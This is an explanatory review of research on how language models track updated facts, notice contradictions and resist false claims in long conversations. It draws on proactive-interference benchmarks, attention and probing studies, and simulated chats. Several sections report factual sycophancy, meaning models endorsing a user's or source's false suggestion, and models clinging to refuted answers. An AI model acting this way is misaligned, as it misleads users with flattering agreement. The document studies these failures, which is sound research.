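# Whether language models notice contradictions and over-weight earlier misinformation in long conversations

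## What it means for a model to track, notice and weigh what was said earlier

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, each piece depending on the text before it. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their makers have trained further to answer messages. People hold conversations with them that run to hundreds of messages, during which plans change, someone misremembers what they wrote an hour ago, or someone states something false as fact. Researchers study how models cope with this under several headings, such as long-context recall, knowledge conflict and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). In each case, they want to know what a model does with an earlier statement once a later one bears on it.

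Words like "notice" and "remember" are shorthand in this field. A model notices a conflict if its reply mentions the conflict or takes it into account, whether or not the model is aware of it.

### How a conversation reaches the model

A chat model retains nothing of the conversation between replies. OpenAI's guide for software developers describes each request to its models as "independent and stateless". The application that runs the chat resends the earlier messages with each new one, and OpenAI charges for them again as input. In the University of Cambridge's programming lesson *Keeping track of information*, GPT-4o mini receives the follow-up "Can you tell more about point 1?" without the earlier messages and responds with a request to clarify which point 1 is meant. Each message from the user or the model is a turn, so by the time a model writes the fortieth turn of a chat, it has received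 the opening message twenty times.

The earlier conversation has to fit into the model's context window, which is the text the model can read when it produces its next reply. The window is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words; *You don't need long context* (2026) uses a ratio of about 1.33 tokens per English word. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists a window of a million tokens for chats with Claude Opus 5.5 and equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so most personal chats should now fit in full.

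When a conversation is too long for the model's context window, software decides which parts the model sees. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, ChatGPT cuts over-long conversations in favour of the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know which parts are gone. Anthropic's *Context windows* recommends "compaction", which replaces older messages with a summary. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* warns that overly aggressive compaction can lose details whose importance only becomes clear later. If a summary kept a false claim but dropped its withdrawal, the model could not tell from the summary that the claim had been withdrawn.

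A model receives a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role (system, developer, user, assistant or tool) that indicates where the message came from and how much authority its instructions have. OpenAI also specifies that an instruction in a later message supersedes a conflicting earlier one of the same rank. No similar rule exists for statements of fact, because no field in the format marks a sentence as true, outdated or withdrawn. When a user retracts a statement, the original stays unchanged in the history, and only the later retraction indicates that it no longer holds.

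Information gets from an old message into a new reply mainly through attention, the central operation of the transformer, which is the design behind most current chat models. In outline, the model computes a list of numbers called a query at the point where the next token is due. Every earlier token has a key, and the match between query and key gives token *k* a score *s*. The model turns the scores into weights *a* that add up to one, then takes the weighted average of a further set of numbers, the tokens' values *v*:

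$$a_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad o = \sum_k a_k v_k$$

The model does this many times, in parallel and in successive layers. (Some newer models combine these layers with others that fold each token into a running state; *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) works with both kinds.) Because the weights add up to one, a larger share for one sentence means a smaller share for the rest. The score measures how well a token matches the query, which need not depend on whether the sentence is true. Two different dates for the same event can both match a question about the date very well. The model gets information about word order, so it can learn to prefer the more recently stated one, but the formula doesn't require it to.

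### A wedding, a moved date and a false claim

Suppose a user planning a wedding with a chat model's help first gives the date as 14 June. Some days later she writes that the venue has flooded and the wedding is now on 21 June. This is an **update**, a later statement that openly replaces an earlier one because the facts or wishes have changed. A careful reader uses 21 June from then on and rechecks whatever depended on the old date, such as the hotel booking. Invitations she posted before the change were still correct at the time, and the answer to "what date did we first plan?" is still 14 June. A model that gives 14 June as the *current* date makes what researchers call an old-value error.

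Much later she asks for a note telling the florist to deliver on the morning of the 14th, before the ceremony. Nothing in the chat suggests that the date has moved back. This is a **contradiction**, meaning two statements in the context that cannot both be true, with nothing to say that one replaces the other. She has probably made a mistake, but perhaps the venue dried out early and she forgot to mention it. Going with the latest statement gave the right answer for the update, but here it might send flowers to an empty hall. A careful reader points to the two dates and asks which one holds, or drafts the note for the 21st and explains why at the top. Under OpenAI's rules, a model should choose between these by weighing the harm from a wrong guess against the nuisance of a question, and where the matter is trivial, it should state an assumption that the user can correct. Asking seems better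 here because a wrong guess could mean the flowers arrive on the wrong day.

Then a bridesmaid falls ill. The user writes that antibiotics cure flu and asks the model to schedule a doctor's visit to get some. Her claim conflicts with medical knowledge, though not with any earlier message, because a virus causes flu and antibiotics act on bacteria. A careful reader tells her so, perhaps adding that doctors do prescribe antibiotics for bacterial infections that can follow flu, and does not treat her confidence as evidence.

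The next day she says that a pharmacist told her she was wrong, and she asks the model to forget what she wrote about antibiotics. This is a **correction**, a later statement that an earlier one was false or should no longer be relied on. Unlike the statement that the update replaced, the antibiotics claim was never true, so a careful reader discards it and everything that depended on it, including the errand in the schedule. If the model went along with the claim at first, its replies will have repeated it, and the history then contains several copies of the error and only one retraction.

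### Three abilities that can fail separately

Handling this chat takes at least three abilities. The model has to *retrieve* a statement, such as the one giving 21 June, from everything else in the chat. It has to *notice* when two statements conflict. And it has to *weigh* each statement according to the evidence behind it.

A model can fail at tracking, noticing or weighing earlier statements while managing the other two. It might answer that the user never mentioned a date, which is a failure of retrieval. It might quote both dates correctly when asked for each, but still write the florist's note for the 14th without mentioning the conflict. Or it might point out the conflict but choose 14 June because that date appears in five messages and 21 June in one, even though all five come from the same abandoned plan.

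This makes single test scores hard to interpret. A correct answer to "when is the wedding?" shows that the model found the right message and preferred it, but not whether it would have flagged the florist's date. A wrong answer does not show which step failed. A model's acknowledgement of new information is also weak evidence that it will use it. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) describes models that receive the right evidence, acknowledge it, and then answer from the interpretation it had just ruled out.

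*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) makes a related distinction between what someone said in a conversation and what remains in effect. It compares plain dialogues with dialogues that also contain rejected or superseded requests. When the user's original requirements still stood after these requests, scores averaged 8.06 percentage points lower than in the plain dialogues. When the requirements changed, the gap was 5.55 points. On average, then, a suggestion the user rejected can lower scores as much as an actual change of plan, which suggests that keeping up with updates is not the models' only difficulty.

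### Context, training and the size of the window

What a model can reproduce about flu comes from training, which adjusts its weights, the numbers that define it, to fit a huge body of text, while the wedding date exists only in the context. Anthropic likens the context window to a "working memory" and contrasts it with the training data. The two also have different limits. The developers' page for one model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a context window of 1,050,000 tokens and a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026. Information about anything that happened after the cutoff has to come from the context.

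*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) points out that the same openness to new text that lets the context supply a missing fact or replace an outdated one also lets it pull the model away from a correct answer. The model can check the user's claim about antibiotics against what it learned in training, but for the florist's date it has only her own messages. Training can also be the less reliable source, for instance when a user pastes in a medical guideline newer than the training cutoff.

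A large context window makes earlier text available to a model but doesn't guarantee that the model will use it well. In 2023 Liu and colleagues found that models of the time used information at the start or end of a long input better than information halfway through, a problem they called "lost in the middle". That finding is now out of date, as models have become much better at plain retrieval. In its September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported results on a test that hides eight near-identical requests in a very long conversation and asks for the reply to a particular one. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on inputs up to a million. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 91.5% and 73.8%.

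Working out what is *currently* true from a long history is harder than finding a passage in it. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 complete logs of 2,048 operations, such as parcels moving between warehouse slots, and asked about the final state. Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Opus 18, with nine more Opus replies hitting the length limit. Both models answered all 40 correctly when they were given the final state directly, so the difficulty lay in following the changes. A wedding chat has only a handful of changes, so we can't infer much from these results about how often a model would get the date wrong.

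Much shorter inputs can be too long for a small model. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a task of following a variable through six steps, with 30 trials at each length. Qwen3-8B's accuracy was already declining by 16,000 tokens, while the larger Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B stayed correct up to 28,000, the longest input tested. Anthropic's engineers attribute such declines partly to the number of relationships a model must capture (*n* tokens have *n*² pairwise relations) and partly to training data, in which short texts outnumber long ones. They describe the decline as gradual rather than sudden. Their explanation is plausible and comes from people who build these systems, but they offer it as background and do not test it.

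### Why firmness alone is no virtue

A model that never changed an answer would get full marks on a test that contained only claims like the one about antibiotics, even though it would also fail to change the wedding date to 21 June.

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, produced something close to this creature. Lee asked small open models multiple-choice questions and then objected, without giving any reason, that the answer seemed wrong. OLMo-2 7B, when it had to answer the objection at once, abandoned 0% of its right answers and repaired 0% of its wrong ones. With room for a reply of up to 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 19.7% and repaired 33.7%. Judged by the first figure in each pair, the version that could not think looks better. Lee puts the net effect in a formula. If *a* is the share of answers right at first, *k* the share of those that the model abandons, and *c* the share of wrong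 answers that it repairs, accuracy changes by

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,c - a\,k$$

and an objection helps whenever *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*). Qwen3-4B started at 66.0% correct, abandoned 13.6% and repaired 43.2%, which works out at a gain of 5.7 points. The formula also means that the same habits do more harm on easy questions, where there are more right answers to lose.

Lee counts outcomes, whereas Shapira and colleagues argue that whether a change of answer was warranted depends on the support available at the time, since good evidence sometimes supports a wrong answer and a baseless assertion is sometimes true. Their standard seems better for conversations, because an evaluator has no answer key for facts such as the user's wedding date but can judge whether the messages so far justified the model's choice.

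Models do sometimes hold too firmly to an earlier answer. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) gave models clues about a video one turn at a time and picked out the turns where a new clue ruled out an answer that had fitted all the earlier clues. Four frontier models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.3, repeated the refuted answer on 14.7% to 29.4% of those turns, and fourteen open-weight models did so on 29% to 65%.

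Shapira and colleagues compared the two failings in the same models, using exam questions and a suggested answer that came either from the user or from a source presented as trustworthy. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and the trustworthy source's 27% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% and 98% of the time. Opus 5 looks far better on factual sycophancy, which means endorsing claims a model would otherwise reject because the user appears to believe them, but it hardly distinguished between the user and the source. This is somewhat defensible, since half of the suggestions were wrong and anyone can type a label like "expert". The other half were right, though, on questions the model had initially answered wrong. Instructions against sycophancy that mentioned only the user also made models less willing to follow the source.

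A fair test therefore needs both statements that deserve acceptance and statements that don't, preferably about the same question. He and colleagues built a test in which each question has a normal answer, a wrong answer that the user pushes, and a third answer that an accompanying passage supports. The model's choice shows whether it kept its normal answer, gave in to the user or followed the passage. In the conflict cases, the passages are deliberately false and following them counts as success, so the test measures whether a model uses supplied text, not whether it is truthful. In the wedding chat, the equivalent would be a model that has 21 June from an earlier message, then gets a message in which the user insists from memory on the 14th and pastes in a new venue contract that gives the 28th.

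## Recall tests in which a fact keeps changing, and what happens inside the model

The moved date is the easiest part of the wedding chat to test because the latest date is indisputably the current one. Researchers can raise the number of changes from one to several hundred and count how often a model still gives the latest value.

Psychologists have run experiments like this on people for about a century, and researchers who test language models have borrowed their terms. **Proactive interference** occurs when earlier information makes later information harder to recall, as when someone who has moved house gives their old address. **Retroactive interference** occurs when later information makes earlier information harder to recall, as when the same person can no longer remember the old address. Old-value errors, such as answering 14 June after the date has changed to 21 June, are the usual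 sign of proactive interference.

### Forty-six facts at once

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested proactive interference with a stream of pairs such as "visual art: Braque" and "tools: hook remover". The stream repeatedly gives each of 46 categories a new value, in shuffled order, so "visual art: Pollock" appears a few lines later. At the end, the model has to list the current value of every category. The number of values per category ranged from 3 to 400.

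Every new value in the stream is marked as an update. The instructions warn the model that the values keep changing, and each old value was right until the next replaced it. The stream contains no lies or contradictions, so the score doesn't show whether a model would notice the florist's wrong date or whether it prefers false claims to true ones.

Wang and Sun ran the test on about 35 models, the newest of them from spring 2025. All of them lost accuracy as the number of values per category grew, by a roughly equal amount with each doubling. Larger models lost it more slowly. Of the models with 50 to 150 billion parameters (weights), all but one had fallen to about 0% accuracy by 400 values per category.

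At 400 values per category, the stream runs to 18,400 pairs, so its length might explain the errors. To check, Wang and Sun kept the length fixed and changed only how many of the 46 categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick got almost everything right when it had to report two categories and less than 5% right when it had to report all 46, a drop that length can't explain. But reporting more categories makes the task larger as well as increasing the interference, since a full reply takes 46 correct retrievals in a row. People also rarely ask a chat model for 46 current values at once, so the two-category result is more relevant to a question about a single wedding date.

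Wang and Sun inserted instructions such as "forget all the previous updates to visual art" late in the stream. With 100 values per category, this changed accuracy by less than ten percentage points, and the wrong answers now clustered just before the inserted line. It worked better to insert a fake exchange in which a user asks for the current values, an assistant answers with invented ones, and the user then announces a new list. With this insertion, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored as well at 150 values as it otherwise did at 30 to 45. However, the fake exchange makes everything before it look like part of a finished task, so it doesn't help a user who still needs some of that earlier information.

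Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did no better than their ordinary counterparts in three of four comparisons. However, Wang and Sun could test them only up to about 100 values because the models' replies ran out of room, and newer reasoning models do much better on a simpler version of the task (below). People who run a model on their own computer often store its weights at lower precision to save memory. *Compress and Forget* (2026) reports that storing weights at 4-bit precision made three open models of 4 to 7 billion parameters worse at Wang and Sun's test. Their performance fell when the values were words but not when they were numbers, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation.

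People seem to find lists of changing facts much easier than language models do. In the psychology experiments that Wang and Sun cite, people's recall of the latest item gets worse at first and then levels off. Wang and Sun's dataset page, *PI-LLM Bench* (published under the account name giantfish-fly), lists human accuracy as 99% or more.

### First values and latest values

Wang and Sun asked only for the latest values. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, gave 39 models the same kind of stream and asked for either the first or the latest value of each category. The streams again had 46 categories, each with 3, 10, 50, 100, 200 or 300 values. Both questions used the same streams, so any difference in accuracy had to come from which value the model was asked to recall.

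With three values per category, the models averaged about 94% accuracy on both first and latest values. Accuracy on first values was 96.0% at 50 values per category, then dropped to 72.9% at 100, 45.5% at 200 and 24.6% at 300. Accuracy on latest values was down to 3% at 300. When results for every number of values are combined, each of the 39 models did better on first values than on latest ones.

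In the most comparable experiments on people, new material usually disrupts memory for old material more than the other way round, so the models show the opposite pattern. Chattaraj and Raj suspect that attention is the cause. Each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the earliest ones feed into everything that follows and may gain extra influence. They did not look inside any model to check this, and they describe their explanations as post hoc. The layout of the streams might also contribute. Each stream starts from 46 initial pairs, one per category, and if these appear together in a block, a model can copy out the opening, whereas the latest values are scattered among old ones. The comparison with people is also loose because a person in a memory experiment can no longer see the list, while the model has all of it in its context window.

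The models made up very few values. Chattaraj and Raj sorted 5,409 errors on first values and 9,753 on latest values, this time from 54 models, including 15 that had not completed every load:

| What the model returned | Errors on first values | Errors on latest values |
|---|---|---|
| No value | 50.8% | 42.5% |
| Another value of the right category | 46.0% | 56.1% |
| A value of another category | 0.6% | 0.7% |
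| A value that was not in the stream | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| A near miss | 1.8% | 0.7% |

More than 97% of the wrong answers came without any sign of uncertainty, so a user who got an outdated value would usually have had no hint that the model had been given several. The large share of missing values is harder to interpret, because a model that leaves out 20 of 46 categories may have failed to recall them or may have stopped writing too early.

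The gap between models is as striking as the average. For each question, Chattaraj and Raj condensed a model's accuracy *A* at the different loads *N* into one number, the area under the curve on a logarithmic scale:

$$\text{score} = \int_{N=3}^{300} A(N)\; d\log_{10}(N+1)$$

A perfect model would score about 188. Claude Opus 4.5 did well on both tasks, scoring 178.4 for recalling first values and 170.3 for recalling latest values. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 186.4 on first values but only 22.0 on latest values. Chattaraj and Raj conclude that reasoning models may be poorly suited to tasks in which facts keep changing.

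The o1 figure deserves some suspicion. If straight lines join the six measured points, a score of 22.0 is just what a model gets for 100% at three values and 0% at every higher load:

$$\frac{100 + 0}{2}\,(\log_{10} 11 - \log_{10} 4) \approx 22.0$$

OpenAI's o4-mini has the same score. A model that gets everything right with three values and nothing right with ten may well have failed to produce a usable reply, rather than mixed up old and new values. The public scoring code on giantfish-fly's page, for instance, gives an empty or unreadable reply the same zero as a wrong one. But this explanation remains a guess, because Chattaraj and Raj excluded sessions in which they could extract fewer than half of the categories. The high score for Opus 4.5 is more reliable, because an unusable reply can't score well.

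Chattaraj and Raj found that a model's size accounted for 49% of the variation in scores on first values but only 6% on latest values, whereas Wang and Sun had found that larger models do better on latest values. Chattaraj and Raj's finding also rests on weak data, because companies rarely publish the sizes of their models and many of the figures are estimates. For example, Chattaraj and Raj list GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano as all having 2,500 billion parameters.

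### One fact that changes many times

In *When Context Changes*, Guo and colleagues used a simpler task. The model reads a list in which one variable is reassigned several times among unrelated lines, then has to give the variable's current value. They began with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024. In lists of 20 lines, it was right 91% of the time when there were two old values and 51% of the time when there were eight. In lists of 80 lines, the figures were 70% and 38%. It was nearly perfect on lists of the same length in which the variable never changed. Longer lists therefore led to more errors only when they contained old values that the model could confuse with the current one.

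Of Qwen's 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of the right variable, and the other two were values of other variables in the list. Larger models from the same period failed in a similar way, but only after more changes. With 64 old values in 320 lines, GPT-4o gave an old value on 7 of 50 lists.

The answer format can hide this pattern even when accuracy stays about the same. On an existing test of changing preferences, Qwen2.5-7B got about 70% right both when it answered in its own words and when it chose from a list. Old preferences made up 82.1% of its errors in the free answers but only 29.4% in multiple choice.

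When a single fact is simply updated, newer reasoning models almost always give the current value. Guo and colleagues wrote chats of 384 message pairs in which a record, such as a meeting room or a pickup locker, goes through 256 old values before its current one. GPT-4o gave an old value in 32 of 36 chats, even when allowed to reason briefly first. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right in all 36, and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 34. GPT-5 did worse on two other tests, but both ask for up to 46 current values at once, which Wang and Sun's control shows makes the task harder. It scored 99.2 out of 188 on latest values in Chattaraj and Raj's test, and the page for Wang and Sun's dataset lists it among the models that fail.

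The same goes for using an update in a decision. In 24 scenarios, models had to book a venue, a caterer and a shuttle, or schedule two sessions, after a long series of revised requirements. GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave the best possible plan in 88 to 95 of 96 attempts. In the remaining attempts, the reply was cut off, missing or in the wrong format. No readable plan relied on an outdated requirement. This is probably the most encouraging result in the set for event planning, although the scenarios were artificial and the rules for which requirements replaced others were unusually explicit.

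### Logs that never state the current value

Guo and colleagues used a different kind of task, based on operation logs. Each operation moves the contents of two, three or four of 16 slots around in a circle, and the log also includes operations that failed or took place only in a test copy. The log doesn't include the slots' final contents, so the model has to work them out by following a long chain of moves without any tools. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 got fewer than half of the answers right.

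All 13 of Opus's wrong answers named a parcel that had been in the slot earlier. Almost any wrong answer would do so, because after 2,048 operations on 16 slots, nearly every parcel will have passed through nearly every slot. The pattern is therefore weak evidence of proactive interference. The visible reasoning suggests that Opus instead made mistakes while tracing the log. In the 31 replies it finished, it traced the slot's contents backwards, and in one of them it followed the chain correctly for 210 moves and then misread a single operation.

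A few extra runs support this reading. GPT-5.6 Sol failed all four logs in a pilot but got all four right when the researchers inserted an accurate list of the slots' contents before the last 512 operations. It also got all four right when they removed the operations irrelevant to the question. Four logs are too few for firm conclusions. Still, a long chat in which each change builds on the last, such as a seating plan that goes through dozens of swaps, resembles these logs more than it resembles a moved date. Restating the full plan occasionally would serve the same purpose as the inserted list.

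### Which old value comes back

The studies differ on which old value a model tends to return. In Guo and colleagues' tests, it was mostly the most recent one. With two old values, Qwen2.5-7B returned the later one in all 54 cases where it wrongly gave an old value. With four old values, it returned the latest in 81.4% of such errors, and with eight, in 43.9%, compared with 12.5% for picking an old value at random. In all seven of its errors with 64 old values, GPT-4o returned one of the two most recent.

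Chattaraj and Raj report nearly the opposite. When models gave an old value instead of the latest one, its position in the sequence, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, averaged 0.12 with three values per category. As the number of values grew, the average moved to about the middle.

The number of changes explains part of the disagreement. In the 2026 workshop version of *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun describe errors that start close to the latest value and move back towards the earliest ones as the load grows. Their examples run up to 400 values in each of 46 categories. Guo and colleagues report positions for Qwen2.5-7B only up to eight old values of one variable, but the share of the most recent old value was already shrinking within that range, which agrees with Wang and Sun's results.

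The figure of 0.12 is hard to reconcile with Wang and Sun's results, because they gave their models almost the same task at the same low load and found errors near the end. The mix of models may explain the difference. Average accuracy at three values per category was about 94%, so a few weak models could have produced most of the errors. One of them, Llama 3.2 1B, has a latest-value score of 1.0 out of 188, so it failed almost completely at every load. Its errors tell us little about how a capable model goes wrong.

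The studies also measure errors differently. Guo and colleagues count how often models return the value just before the current one and compare this with chance. Chattaraj and Raj average the positions of the wrong answers, and an average near the middle could mean that models prefer middle values, that they pick at random, or that some errors come from the beginning and others from the end. When a fact has changed only a few times, the evidence suggests that a capable model's most likely error is the value just before the current one. The pattern after hundreds of changes is less clear, since Wang and Sun find a bias towards the earliest values and Chattaraj and Raj don't.

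### Mentioning an old value again

Guo and colleagues wrote 1,200 dialogues in which a user changes preferences about food, music or ways of learning. Each dialogue ends with a question about one current preference. In half of them, the user says shortly before the question that they are "still thinking about" an old choice. Qwen2.5-7B answered with an old preference 84.8% of the time in those dialogues, compared with 14.5% in the dialogues without the remark.

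Some of these answers are defensible, because a person could take the remark as a change of mind. GPT-4o's accuracy also fell, from 94.5% to 79.7%. When the researchers instead described the old value in the remark as "an earlier choice" that "is no longer current", GPT-4o made no old-value errors in these dialogues, but Qwen still gave an old value 25.5% of the time.

To isolate the effect of position, they took 600 dialogues and moved the same remark, which said explicitly that the value was out of date, either close to the question or further back. All other messages about preferences stayed in place. Qwen gave an old value in 14.8% of the dialogues when the remark was 20 to 32 messages away and in 36.7% when it was 2 to 8 messages away. In one dialogue, the user switches from visual learning to reading and later adds that visual learning is no longer current, but Qwen answers "visual".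 GPT-4o gave no old values with the remark in either position.

The effect was smaller in a more varied set of dialogues, where Qwen's rate rose from 21.7% to 27.8% and Llama-3.1-8B's didn't rise at all. It seems to be a weakness of some small models, but it is awkward for corrections, because a speaker usually has to mention a claim again to withdraw it. Clearer instructions don't always help. Telling the models in the question that later mentions of earlier choices were not updates raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the ambiguous dialogues from 79.7% to 88.7% but lowered Qwen's from 12.3% to 7.3%.

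### The current value is still there

A model that answers with an old value may have lost the current value somewhere in its layers, or it may still have the current value but copy the old one. Guo and colleagues tried to determine which happens in open models, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect.

At every layer, a model computes a list of numbers for each token, called the hidden state. The researchers took the hidden state *h* from the final layer, at the point where the answer was due, and trained a probe on it. A probe is a simple classifier. This one estimated the probability *q* that each of 21 possible values *v*, such as "vegan" or "jazz", was the current one:

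$$q(v \mid h) = \text{softmax}(Wh + b)_v$$

The probe learns the numbers *W* and *b*, and softmax is the same operation that turns attention scores into weights adding up to one. Each probe made predictions only for dialogues it had not trained on.

When the model answered with an old value, the probe still gave the current value an average probability of 84.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 82.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. When the researchers shuffled the training labels so that the probe had nothing real to learn, the probability was between 3.2% and 6.4%. After an adjustment for length, the probe did about seven points worse on these failures than on correct answers, so the current value was still readable, though slightly less so.

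The probe's success is good evidence that the information survives in the hidden state, but weaker evidence about how the model uses it. The probe learns its own way of reading the hidden state, and the model's output step may read it differently.

### What tips the choice

Attention is the obvious place to look next, since it determines which earlier tokens feed into the answer. At the position where the answer was due, Guo and colleagues added up the attention *A* that went to mentions of old values and to the current value, and computed the share of the old ones:

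$$\rho_{\text{old}} = \frac{A_{\text{old}}}{A_{\text{old}} + A_{\text{current}}}$$

A model runs many attention computations, called heads, in parallel. Averaged over all heads in Qwen and adjusted for length, the share of attention on old values was 19.4 percentage points higher when the model gave an old value than when it answered correctly. In Llama the difference was only 1.2 points, and the margin of error included zero. So both models make the same mistake, but only Qwen shows a clear shift of attention when it does. Guo and colleagues also found that conflicting updates shifted attention towards old values in five models, compared with dialogues of the same length without such an update. This happened even when the answer was right, so a shift of attention doesn't by itself produce an error.

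A correlation in one model leaves open what causes what, and the next experiment addressed this by transplanting parts. For each of 120 lists that Qwen had got wrong, the researchers made a twin that Qwen got right. The twin had the same values in the same places, but its earlier lines assigned them to other variables, so the variable in the question had no old values. They then reran the failed list while replacing one component with its counterpart from the successful run. They measured the gap between the model's score for the current answer and its score for the old one. If this gap is $g_0$ in the failed run, $g_1$ in the successful run and $g$ after a replacement, the recovery in percent is

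$$R = \frac{g - g_0}{g_1 - g_0} \times 100$$

An *R* of 0 means the replacement changed nothing, and 100 means it closed the whole gap. Replacing hidden states in late layers gave 78.1 on average, while replacing them in early and middle layers gave −0.5. Replacing the attention keys of the old values gave 49.2. Replacing the key of the *current* value gave −21.3, which moved the model further towards the wrong answer. The choice between values therefore seems to happen in the late layers, and much of the error comes from how well the old values match the question.

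Guo and colleagues looked for the heads responsible in Pythia-160M, which is small enough that they could remove each of its 144 heads in turn. They used one set of examples to identify the heads that favoured old values, then removed those heads on another set. This corrected 38.4% of the old-value errors, compared with 8.7% when they removed the same number of random heads from the same layers. Removing the heads that seemed to favour the current value caused hardly more errors than removing random heads.

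In Pythia-160M, errors could also develop after the update. In 121 matched failures, the model already favoured the old value right after the update in 39 cases, and in the other 82 it switched to the old value only as more text followed. Repairing the key of the update corrected 92.8% of the errors if the question came immediately, but only 8.7% if the rest of the conversation, with another mention of the old value, came first. These details may not carry over to the models people talk to. With about 160 million parameters, Pythia is tiny by current standards, and it gave old values in 129 of 144 trials in this experiment, while Qwen2.5-7B did so in one of 72.

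### Many old values against one current value

Guo and colleagues offer a simple mathematical account of how a model can have the right value and still pick another. They imagine a model with a single layer that copies each value with a probability equal to its share of attention. Suppose the current value has the score $s_c$ and each of *k* old values has the lower score $s_o$. The probability of copying the current value is then

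$$P(\text{current}) = \frac{e^{s_c}}{e^{s_c} + k\,e^{s_o}} = \frac{1}{1 + k\,e^{-(s_c - s_o)}}$$

Suppose the current value has an attention score of 2 and each old value has a score of 1. The current value gets 73% of the attention when there is one old value, 48% when there are three, and 25% when there are eight. Its score hasn't changed, and it still matches the question better than any old value does, but the eight old values together get three times as much attention.

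But this can't be the whole explanation. With eight different old values, each gets only about 9%, so the current value is still the most likely answer. In most of these experiments, the models always produced the most likely next token, so under this explanation they would have been right every time. When a model gives an old value instead, that value must outweigh the current one on its own, at least somewhere in the network.

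Repetition can cause this. If the three old mentions in the example all name the same date, their shares add up to 52%, and the outdated date becomes the most likely answer even though each mention is a worse match. This result is calculated rather than measured, but it is consistent with how a repeated old value affected Qwen.

Position may also contribute. Many models encode word order by rotating each token's queries and keys by an angle that depends on its position, which makes the attention score rise and fall with distance as a sum of waves. Guo and colleagues give an example with a single wave that repeats every ten positions. If the current value is one position away and the old value is five away, the odds are about 6 to 1 in favour of the current one. Adding five tokens after both values changes the distances to 6 and 10 and reverses the odds, even though the values are still in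 the same order. Real models combine many waves and can learn to favour recent text over the distances that matter, so the example shows only that the design doesn't guarantee this preference.

In 48 cases where Pythia-160M wrongly answered with an old value, the best-matching old value had an average advantage of only about 1.3 to 1 over the current value in one attention head. Together, the old values received 60% of that head's attention, and the current value received 40%.

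### Redirecting attention

If misplaced attention causes the errors, moving it should correct them. Guo and colleagues picked certain heads and, just before the answer, added a number *β* to the attention scores of the current value and subtracted it from those of the old values. For five models, they set *β* separately for each dialogue, just high enough to bring the ratio of current to old attention up to a target, with an upper limit of 8. In the example with eight old values, that ratio starts at about 1 to 3. Raising it to 55 to 1, the target for most of the models, requires a *β* of about 2.5. The current value then gets 98% of the attention that goes to the current and old values combined.

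The researchers compared this with a much simpler fix, a message before the question that states the current value. The figures are the percentage of correct answers on 960 preference dialogues:

| Model | Unchanged | Attention redirected | Written reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.5 | 95.2 | 99.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 27.7 | 93.1 | 68.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.7 | 88.6 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.4 | 81.4 | 98.4 |
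| Gemma-2-9B | 47.1 | 91.9 | 82.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (fixed *β*) | 37.6 | 68.9 | 88.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B (fixed *β*) | 40.5 | 41.7 | 98.5 |

In the five models with an adjustable *β*, the change left at least 98% of the originally correct answers intact. Shifting attention at random positions had almost no effect, and shifting it in the wrong direction lowered accuracy. These results are the strongest evidence that attention affects the choice of answer in models other than Qwen and Pythia, including Llama, where the earlier measurement found no clear difference between failures and correct answers. They don't prove that misplaced attention caused Llama's errors, because a strong enough shift could also correct errors that had another cause.

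The method is seriously limited as a remedy because choosing which scores to raise requires already having identified the current value. A program does this by matching the fixed phrases that introduce updates in these dialogues, so the program could answer the question by itself. The method also requires access to the model's internals, and Guo and colleagues tuned it on dialogues with the same topics and sentence patterns as the test dialogues. With a fixed *β*, it corrected only 13 of Qwen2.5-14B's 491 old-value errors. The written reminder raised accuracy in all seven models, and a user who knows that the wedding is on 21 June can add one to any chat.

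## Simulated conversations: memory, rules and early wrong turns

A list of reassigned variables only loosely resembles a chat, where facts are mixed in with advice and digressions, and the model's replies become part of what it reads next. Real chats are mostly private and have no answer key, so researchers usually have language models write the whole conversation or at least play the user.

### Ten million tokens of invented chat

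*Beyond a Million Tokens* (Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues, 2025) introduces BEAM, a set of 100 invented chats with 2,000 questions about them. The chats range in length from about 100,000 tokens to ten million.

Each chat is built from a plan that gives the user a job, a personality, relatives and friends, and a timeline of events. A language model divides the plan into stages and writes short notes on what happens in each. GPT-4.1 then adds notes that create contradictions, updates and standing instructions, because the basic plans contain too few of them. Llama 3.3 70B turns the notes into the user's messages, and a model acting as the assistant answers them. The longest chats use ten connected plans, for instance three about preparing for a trip, five about the trip and two about its aftermath.

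GPT-4.1-mini drafts the questions, and a human reviewer discards the faulty ones. Each chat has two questions for each of ten abilities, such as recalling a fact, using its latest value, putting events in order, or declining to answer when the chat doesn't contain the information. For most abilities, annotators break the ideal answer into small points, and a judge model scores each point 0, 0.5 or 1.

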